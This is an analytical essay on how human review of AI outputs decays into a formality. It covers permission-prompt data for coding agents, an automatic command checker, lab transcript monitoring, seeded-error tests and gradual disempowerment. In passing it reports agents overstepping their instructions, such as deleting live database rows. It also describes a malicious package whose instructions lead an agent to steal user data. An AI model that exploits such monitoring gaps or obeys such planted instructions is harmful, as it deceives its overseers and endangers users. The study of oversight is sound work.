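European law gives firms a reason to involve a person in decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. A lender whose employee makes the final decision can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because the decision wasn't solely automated. Under guidance from European data protection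 authorities, a token human gesture is not enough, but it is much easier for a lender to show that an employee signed off than for anyone else to show that the employee didn't think about the decision.

The second reason is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. As Naito summarises it, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to monitor it and to detect and deal with anomalies. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias and to override the system. The law therefore requires more than having a person present, but an inspector can quickly confirm that a firm has appointed somebody, trained them and given them a stop button, while finding out what share of errors they catch takes a test. Naito also points out that such rules presuppose that reviewers can scrutinise everything they approve, regardless of volume.

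Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Firms may still appoint reviewers early to be ready or to reassure customers.

A reviewer can also be useful to a firm as somebody to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the reviewer similarly absorbs responsibility for a system they have little real control over.

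In the illustration, escaping blame affects review differently from a fixed B. Suppose the reviewer's presence lets the firm escape 30% of the loss from every error that gets through. If the reviewer reads nothing, this is worth $3 per output, enough to keep the reviewer in place. But the benefit shrinks as the reviewer catches more errors, so it also gives the firm a reason to review less. The firm's own loss per error falls from $1,000 to $700. When reading costs $2.50 a minute, the firm cuts reading time from 1.4 minutes to 0.7, and the catch rate falls from 50% to 29%. Reading now stops at $3.50 a minute instead of $5.

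Lawmakers could reduce this effect by making the firm liable whether or not a person approved the output. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that organisations explicitly test whether reviewers can question outputs and change outcomes, rather than merely claim to have a human in the loop. If a regulator required such tests, at least some of B would depend on review quality.

### Vehicle inspectors, rating agencies and auditors

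Better evidence about competition comes from older kinds of review, in which private firms carry out inspections that the law has long required. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price. Most stations also sold repairs, and the owner of a car that failed was 11% less likely to come back the following year.

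Overall, 93% of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after Bennett and colleagues allowed for differences in the cars, their mileage and the neighbourhood. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means that roughly one in a hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The first competitor had about three times this effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth competitor.

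Stations in busy areas might pass more cars for reasons unrelated to competition, so Bennett and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They first looked at 442 stations that tested only the vehicles of the organisations that owned them, such as utilities and city governments. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby.

Another test used a rule that differed by model year. A mechanic can make a faulty car pass by erasing the fault codes from its computer, but the computer then reports that some of its self-checks are incomplete. Cars from the 2000 model year or earlier could pass with up to two incomplete self-checks, and newer cars with at most one. If stations were cheating by erasing codes, competition should have had more effect on the older cars.

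| Group | Rise in pass rate per additional rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Model year 2000 or earlier | 0.25 |
| Model year 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Established stations | 0.07 |
| Stations open for a year or less | 0.29 |
| Luxury cars | about 0 |

New stations responded about four times as strongly as established ones, which fits the experiment in which people took more risks when they were behind. Forty per cent of new stations closed within a year, so they urgently needed customers. Owners of luxury cars were less likely than other owners to switch stations when rivals were nearby, so a station had less to gain by passing their cars.

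Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, mostly of an older test, estimated that between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail passed fraudulently. If the same was true here, between 9% and 14% of cars should have failed, and each additional rival lowered the catch rate by about 0.6 to 1 percentage point. This rough estimate suggests that a few competitors made inspection worse without making it nominal.

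Stations could not respond to competition by dropping the inspection, because inspections were what they sold and the law required one for every car. This is the case of a large B, and as the illustration predicts, competition changed inspection quality instead. The risk of punishment was fairly low. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits and suspended or revoked 175 licences, equal to about 1.5% of the number of stations in the study.

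The comparison with AI is limited because car owners wanted a lenient inspector, while most people who buy software or a medical opinion don't want errors in it. They want it quickly, so competition would usually shorten the review without giving the reviewer a reason to approve work they know is bad. The emissions data are closer to cases where the customer benefits from the error, such as a borrower whose loan application an AI has scored too generously.

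Companies that issue bonds also want a favourable verdict, and they pay the credit rating agencies that rate them. Bennett and colleagues report, citing Becker and Milbourn (2011), that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. The higher ratings pleased issuers but gave investors less accurate information. Giving higher ratings broke no explicit law, unlike passing a faulty car, so a regulator would have had more trouble punishing it.

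*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether a different arrangement could make such review more honest. The law required certain factories to have their pollution audited, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

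The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much each one mattered. But all the factories had an auditor before and after, so the improvement came from better audits rather than more auditors. An AI developer that picks and pays its own outside evaluators is in much the same position as the factories before the trial.

### Coding agents and their makers

Nobody has published comparable data on how competition affects the review of AI outputs. The closest figures are Anthropic's data on how developers set up permission prompts in Claude Code. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had practically equivalent rules, such as permission to run anything through Python. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five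 weeks. Sixty-two per cent of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

These developers removed themselves from review, at least for some commands, rather than becoming nominal reviewers. This fits the case where B is zero, because a developer working alone gains nothing from having pressed Yes and has to stop work for each prompt. Developers who keep the prompts and press Yes without reading are harder to explain this way. Some may work for employers who require the prompts, and others may never have changed the settings.

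Competition between firms can't fully explain these choices. Prompts are annoying, and someone programming for fun has as much reason to switch them off as a company with a deadline. But competition can add to the incentive. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode, in which a second model checks commands, complete about 25% more pull requests. If auto mode caused the whole difference, a company that kept manual prompts would complete a fifth fewer pull requests than a rival that used auto mode. Part of the difference may reflect which teams chose auto mode.

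Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code in August 2026 and said in October that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. Customers on the Enterprise plan could still choose, but Anthropic planned to change their default too. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

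The new default, auto mode, removes human review for users who had been reading every command, but it adds a check for those who had allowed everything, because it does not apply rules broad enough to let any code run. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because tired engineers were starting to bypass the prompts entirely.

Anthropic's own tests, including a controlled study of how often people catch dangerous commands, support auto mode. But the company also earns more when its agents work for longer without interruption, and it advertises auto mode partly as a way to achieve this. OpenAI's Codex has a similar automatic mode. Competition over speed could explain why both companies made this change, but so could their users having the same complaint.

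Waiting for people may hold up even more work inside the companies that build these systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. An hour-long session would then have 12 minutes of work and 48 of waiting, so making the AI ten times faster would save only about 11 minutes. Some of this waiting is for new instructions rather than review. Still, as agents become faster, a minute of review holds up more work, so c rises even for a company with no competitors.

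Pistillo and colleagues argue that competition increases the pressure, because AI companies expect an early lead to grow once their models help build the next generation. They calculate that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside these companies. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so people read roughly one in every one to two million.

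The number of transcripts is enough to explain a share that small, even without competition. Reading them all at one minute each would take about 20,000 to 40,000 people working full time. Companies have handed this work to other AI systems, and nobody claims that a person approved each transcript.

Senior people still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Here B is probably large, since regulators and the public expect somebody to be responsible, so the illustration suggests that people will stay in these roles longest, whether or not they examine much. But a bad release could cause enormous losses, which is a strong reason to review each release properly. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI systems increasingly run the safety tests and summarise the results that the decision-makers see. An executive could then spend days on a decision and still depend on the AI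 for most of the evidence.

### The argument about gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that the same process could happen to whole societies, without any AI seizing power. They called this "gradual disempowerment". In their account, companies and governments replace people with AI one step at a time because each step makes them more competitive. As they come to depend less on people's work and judgement, they also have less reason to serve people's interests.

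*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes an end state much like nominal review. People still vote and elected representatives still ratify decisions, but AI systems have in effect already made those decisions. In Sahoo's account, institutions first bypass human deliberation because they see it as an expensive bottleneck. People then lose the expertise to challenge the AI's decisions, so bypassing them seems even more sensible. Sahoo's simulations reach a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if governments adopt measures such as formal ways to contest decisions. Sahoo therefore recommends intentional inefficiency, including protected budgets for long-term work and a requirement that people deliberate on some decisions themselves.

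These dates come from a short workshop paper and have not been tested. The model also assumes a threshold below which institutions lack the resources to rebuild their lost abilities, so the irreversibility it finds is largely built into its assumptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* objects more generally that researchers can't infer the effects of competition from incentives alone and have to establish them in each setting. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* agrees that human review is fragile, but argues that liability, simulated practice and tools that make agents' behaviour easier to follow could preserve it.

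The Gujarat trial also suggests that review can recover after it has become a formality, since the audits improved when the auditors no longer depended on the factories for their income. But those auditors still knew how to measure pollution. If the reviewers of AI systems have lost the skill to recognise errors, changing who pays them would not be enough.

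## Telling real review from nominal review in data

In the Gujarat trial, researchers could tell that the audits had improved because other people repeated some of the measurements. A company that logs only its reviewers' verdicts has nothing to compare them with. The company can calculate an approval rate from the log, but that rate can be the same for a developer who reads every command and one who reads none.

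For example, if 3% of commands are bad, a developer who rejects all the bad commands and no others has an approval rate of 97%. A developer who rejects 3% of commands at random has the same approval rate, regardless of how many commands are bad.

The approval rate limits the catch rate, because reviewers can't catch more bad outputs than they reject. If they approve 97% of outputs and 10% of outputs are bad, they catch at most 30% of the bad ones. A high approval rate can therefore show that review is poor if errors are known to be common, but it can't show that review is good.

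Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%, and the company's August announcement put it at 97%, so the rejection rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. If users never reject good commands, the agent may be proposing fewer bad ones, or users may be catching fewer of them. The two figures may also cover different users, since many people have switched off some of their prompts.

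Anthropic contrasts the 3% with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude presents them for approval. This shows that users are willing to say no. But a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and plans probably deserve rejection more often than single commands do. The contrast suggests that people read plans more closely, but it doesn't show how many bad plans they catch.

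### Review times and later outcomes

Review times set another upper limit on how much real review could have happened, as they did for Cigna's doctors. They are slightly more informative when outputs differ in length. A developer who spends two seconds on `npm test` and two seconds on a forty-line script probably isn't reading the script. Spending longer on the script shows only that the developer responds to its length, not that they respond to its quality.

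The later outcomes of approved and rejected outputs are better evidence of whether review was real. Suppose two developers each review 2,000 commands, 60 of which are bad, and each approves 1,940. Experts then re-examine every command.

| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad commands among the 60 rejected | 50 | 2 |
| Bad commands among the 1,940 approved | 10 | 58 |
| Catch rate h | 83% | 3% |
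| False-rejection rate f | 0.5% | 3% |

Responsiveness is above zero exactly when bad outputs are more common among rejected outputs than among approved ones. Checking the 60 rejections is quick, and finding that 50 were justified would be strong evidence that the first developer's review is substantive. Estimating the catch rate is harder because it also depends on how many bad commands were approved. There are ten among the 1,940 approved commands, so a random sample of 200 would contain about one.

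An organisation that judges review by outcomes instead of calling in experts faces what economists call the selective labels problem. Nobody sees what a rejected command would have done, because it never runs, and the harm from an approved command may stay hidden. If a reviewer catches 30 bad commands and misses 30, and ten of the misses come to light, the catch rate appears to be 75% when it is 50%.

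Anthropic used later outcomes to compare manual approval with auto mode. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, rating the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

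These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the system flags sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, serious harm per session would be slightly more common in auto mode. The people who use each mode may also do different work. The comparison is some evidence in favour of auto mode, but it is not enough to calculate a catch rate.

### A second reviewer

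An organisation can also ask a second person to review the same outputs without seeing the first verdicts. The rate at which the two agree is almost useless for telling real review from nominal review, because two people who each reject 3% of outputs at random agree 94% of the time.

A better method is to take the bad outputs that the second reviewer finds and calculate the share that the first reviewer also rejected. If the second reviewer finds 40 and the first had rejected 10 of those, we can estimate the first reviewer's catch rate at about 25% without knowing the total number of bad outputs.

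This estimate assumes that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. Suppose there are 100 bad commands, half easy to spot and half so subtle that neither reviewer ever notices them. Each reviewer catches 80% of the easy ones, or 40. On average, 32 of the second reviewer's 40 are also on the first reviewer's list, so the estimated catch rate is 80%, twice the true rate of 40%.

The second reviewer also makes false rejections, which far outnumber the correct ones when errors are rare. Among 10,000 commands with an error rate of 0.3%, a reviewer who catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones raises about 127 objections that someone then has to settle, and only 27 of them are right.

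### The tester study

Seeded errors avoid most of these difficulties because the organisation knows the right answer in advance. The share that a reviewer rejects estimates h directly, whatever the error rate in ordinary work. Employers can also pay reviewers for catching seeded errors, but the measurement works without payment.

Anthropic ran the largest published test of this kind on permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran auto mode's check on the same commands. It reports the totals and the number of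 cases in which only one of the two, the tester or the check, rejected the command. The other counts follow by subtraction.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands (95% confidence interval about 11.6% to 15.8%) and auto mode caught 89% (about 87% to 91%), so chance can't explain the gap.

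The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a backup. They rejected only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or 5%. Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed level. The drop looks like fatigue, although the testers started far below the perfect reviewer in Turan's simulation. It could also be learning. If a tester first estimates that one command in 20 is dangerous, and holds that estimate about as firmly as if it came from 20 earlier commands, it should fall to one in 70 after 50 harmless ones. A rationally inattentive tester would then read less even without being tired. Unless the vendor timed the swap at random, the testers who reached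 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The 13.6% may not carry over to developers at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so L was close to zero for them and they had little reason to read. But people who know somebody is evaluating them may be more careful than usual, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to spot than a cloud role with slightly too much power. These differences could bias the figure in opposite directions, and the study can't show which effect is larger. The confidence interval doesn't account for them, since it reflects only the number of testers.

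Each tester saw one seed, so the study measures an average and can't show how individual testers behaved. Perhaps 14% of testers read every prompt and the rest read none, or perhaps every tester read about one prompt in seven. A second seed would have distinguished these cases, because about 143 testers would have caught both seeds in the first case and about 19 in the second. Choosing reviewers more carefully could help a company in the first case but not in the second.

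The comparison also has no false-rejection rate for either side, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post reports one for auto mode. The version it tested blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out oversteps that nobody noticed, because all 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later.

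Ordinary users reject 3% of prompts, which gives a rough estimate of how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If the testers rejected them at about that rate throughout, their responsiveness fell from 0.14 early on to 0.02 after 50 prompts, and the later figure is close to nominal review. If they instead rejected 13.6% of commands, whether or not they were harmless, their responsiveness was zero throughout.

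Finally, Anthropic sells the product that did better, and chose what to publish. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims. Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier post than in the headline comparison, and called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

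### How many seeds an organisation needs

Suppose a company tests a reviewer with planted bad outputs and wants to be 95% confident that the reviewer catches at least half of all bad outputs. A reviewer who catches half on average has only a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of catching five out of five, so a perfect score on five is enough. If the reviewer misses one, the test needs eight planted outputs in total, and if the reviewer misses two, it needs eleven.

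Good reviewers sometimes miss seeds too, so the company has to plan for more than five. The table shows how many it needs for a 90% chance that the reviewer passes.

| Reviewer's true catch rate | Seeds needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11 |
| 80% | 23 |
| 70% | about 50 |
| 60% | about 210 |

If one prompt in 100 is a seed, a reviewer must answer 2,300 prompts to see 23 seeds. That is feasible for a developer who answers 100 a day, but not for a committee that approves ten model releases a year. A company that only wants to know its average catch rate can pool seeds across reviewers, as Anthropic did.

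Seeds can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In the running example, a developer who faced an error rate of 0.07% approved everything unread, while one who faced 1% caught 94% of bad commands. The first developer will start reading if the company adds one seed per 100 prompts, the developer knows about it, and missing a seed is as unpleasant as missing a real error. The company then measures a catch rate of about 94%, but the rate drops to zero when the seeding stops. To measure ordinary behaviour, the company would have to use very few seeds or keep their number secret. To improve the review, it should use many seeds and tell the developer how many there are.

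### Is low attention rational?

A catch rate of 14% could come from a sensible decision not to read or from a bias. Economists have tests that distinguish the two without assuming a particular cost function for attention, such as Shannon's. The tests require data on how often people choose each action in each state, which for a reviewer means ε, h and f. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) sets out three of these tests.

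Caplin and Martin published the first test in 2015. It checks whether the reviewer could do better by changing every verdict of one kind, for example by rejecting everything they now approve. With L = 100 and r = 1, approving a group of commands is better than rejecting it only if fewer than 0.99% of them are bad. Suppose the error rate is 3% and a developer catches half of the bad commands while rejecting 0.5% of the good ones. About 1.5% of the approved commands are then bad, so the developer fails the test. Rejecting everything would lose less, which means the developer made poor use of whatever they learned from reading.

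That verdict depends on using the right stakes. An employee who bears only a tenth of the loss has L = 10, which raises the limit to 9.1%, so the same behaviour passes. A reviewer who fails with the employer's stakes but passes with their own has an incentive problem, not a bias. The developer may also be wrong about the error rate. With the employer's stakes, someone who approves everything unread passes whenever fewer than 0.99% of commands are bad, so a pass is not evidence of substantive review.

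Caplin and Dean's test, also from 2015, compares the same person under different stakes. It asks whether they could gain by swapping the attention they pay in one situation with the attention they pay in another. Say a developer answers equally many prompts in a test environment, where L = 10, and a live one, where L = 100, with the same ε and r. Swapping the two levels of care would take the same total effort, and would raise the average losses, added over the two environments, by

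ε(100 − 10)(h_live − h_test).

If this is negative, the swap would improve matters. A rationally inattentive developer must therefore catch at least as large a share of bad commands in the live environment as in the other. A developer who catches a smaller share there is misallocating attention, however much effort reading takes.

Caplin and colleagues introduce the third test, which checks whether attention responds to incentives at all. If people have a fixed capacity for attention, they can redirect it but can't increase it, so the way they review in one situation should never be one that would have served them better in another. The developer fails this test if h is higher in the live environment and f is no higher, because the same care would have improved the developer's decisions in the test environment too. If h and f both rise, the developer may just have become more inclined to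 say No.

Caplin and colleagues applied the tests to earlier experiments. In one by Dean and Neligh, people saw 100 balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer raised their chance of winning a cash prize by 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 67% to 71%, 72% and 75%, which is too large a difference to be chance. This is consistent with Caplin and Dean's test but contradicts fixed capacity. Experiments in which people judged which shape was most common or counted dots also contradicted fixed capacity, although the estimates from the shape experiment failed Caplin and Dean's test too.

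However, higher rewards made no clear difference when people judged the size of an angle. Caplin and colleagues suggest that extra effort doesn't help much with such tasks. The same may be true of reviewing some commands. Higher stakes can get a developer to open the page that lists a role's permissions, but that won't help if the developer doesn't understand the list.

Nobody can run these tests on Anthropic's results, because the study didn't vary the stakes or report how often testers rejected harmless commands. A company could run them by placing seeds in both test and live environments and recording false rejections in each.

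### Umpires under review

Professional tennis has unusually complete data of this kind. Since 2006, players at major tournaments have been able to challenge an umpire's call. A camera system called Hawk-Eye, which has an average error of 3.6 mm, then decides whether the ball was in. The roles are reversed from those of a developer reviewing an AI agent, since here a machine corrects people, but the data show how people change their judgements when their calls are checked.

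Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, studied 698 tennis matches at 35 tournaments. At seven of the tournaments, cameras recorded every bounce but players couldn't yet challenge calls, so the correct call is known both with and without challenges. Data from challenges alone would have covered only about 2.6% of points, and only those where a player disagreed with the call.

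Without challenges, umpires got 13.9% of calls wrong when the ball landed within 100 mm of a line. With challenges, they got about 1.1 percentage points fewer wrong after controls, a difference that could be due to chance. The kinds of mistake changed much more clearly. Umpires became 8.6 points more likely to call a ball in when it had landed up to 20 mm out, and 4.1 points less likely to call a ball out when it had landed up to 20 mm in. On the closest serves, the overall error rate rose by 7.3 points from about 32%.

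Almog and colleagues attribute this to what happens after a successful challenge. If the umpire wrongly called the ball in, the challenger wins the point, but a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point, often in front of angry players and a crowd. Using a model of rational inattention, Almog and colleagues estimate that umpires cared roughly twice as much about wrong "out" calls once players could challenge.

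This supports the idea that experienced people adjust which mistakes they make according to the consequences, as a rationally inattentive reviewer would. The evidence is limited because only seven tournaments had no challenges, nearly all of them came earlier than the others, and the shift took more than a year to appear fully. Umpires were also already near the limit of what they could see on these calls, so changing the stakes mostly shifted their threshold for making a call and did little to improve their ability to tell correct calls from incorrect ones.

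### Measuring reliance on advice

When reviewers can accept or override an AI's recommendation, researchers often call their reliance appropriate if they accept it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on it too much.

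Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow an AI's advice from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer, so measuring it requires the person to record their own answer first. The appropriate level is the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who picks between the two answers using all the available information.

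Suppose a developer and an automatic check disagree about 100 commands. Half are routine, and the check is right on about 90% of those. The other half change somebody's access, and the check is right on only about 30% of those. Always following the check gives 60 correct verdicts. Following it on routine commands and overriding it on the others gives 80, which is 20 more than the better of the two gets alone. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of this gain.

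| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the check on routine commands | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Follows the check on access changes | 30 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts | 60 | 50 |
| Best possible at the same reliance level | 72 | 80 |
| Loss from the wrong reliance level | 40% | 0 |
| Loss from poor discrimination | 60% | 150% |

Developer B follows the check exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker would, but in the wrong cases. B would have done better by always following it. A manager who tracked only how often people override the check would prefer B to A. The two losses also need different remedies. Telling A how accurate the check is might fix the first, but fixing the second requires A to recognise which commands the check gets wrong.

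### When the measure becomes the target

An organisation that starts judging reviewers by one of these measures gives them a reason to improve the number without improving the review. The umpires did not set out to do this, but they still shifted towards the kind of mistake that was less embarrassing when exposed.

An approval-rate target is the easiest to meet without real review, since a developer who has to reject at least 5% of commands can pick them at random. A minimum review time leads people to leave the prompt open while they do something else. Later outcomes are harder to fake, but reviewers can choose which mistakes to make. A reviewer who has to justify rejections will reject only blatant errors, and one who is blamed for every approved error will reject anything doubtful. Managers can also lower the number of known errors by not investigating.

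Second reviews stop being independent if the two reviewers talk, or if the second learns that objections cause trouble. The measure of reliance depends on an honest first answer. A developer who always writes down what they expect the automatic check to recommend will almost never disagree with it, and reliance can't be measured without disagreements. The tests with varied stakes work only if reviewers don't know which situations the company is comparing.

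A reviewer can catch planted errors (seeds) without careful review by rejecting everything or learning to recognise the seeds. Reviewers can also warn each other, so each seed may work only once. The company can cheat by planting errors that are easy to spot, and a firm that sells an automatic check can plant the kind its product blocks best. Mixing in outputs known to be good removes the reward for rejecting everything, and having an outsider choose the seeds makes it harder for the company to pick easy ones.

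Even a fair test with planted errors covers only the errors that somebody thought to plant. Willison imagines a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before it runs the tests. The command looks like ordinary setup, but the program it runs steals the user's data. A developer who has caught every planted disk-wiping command could easily approve it.
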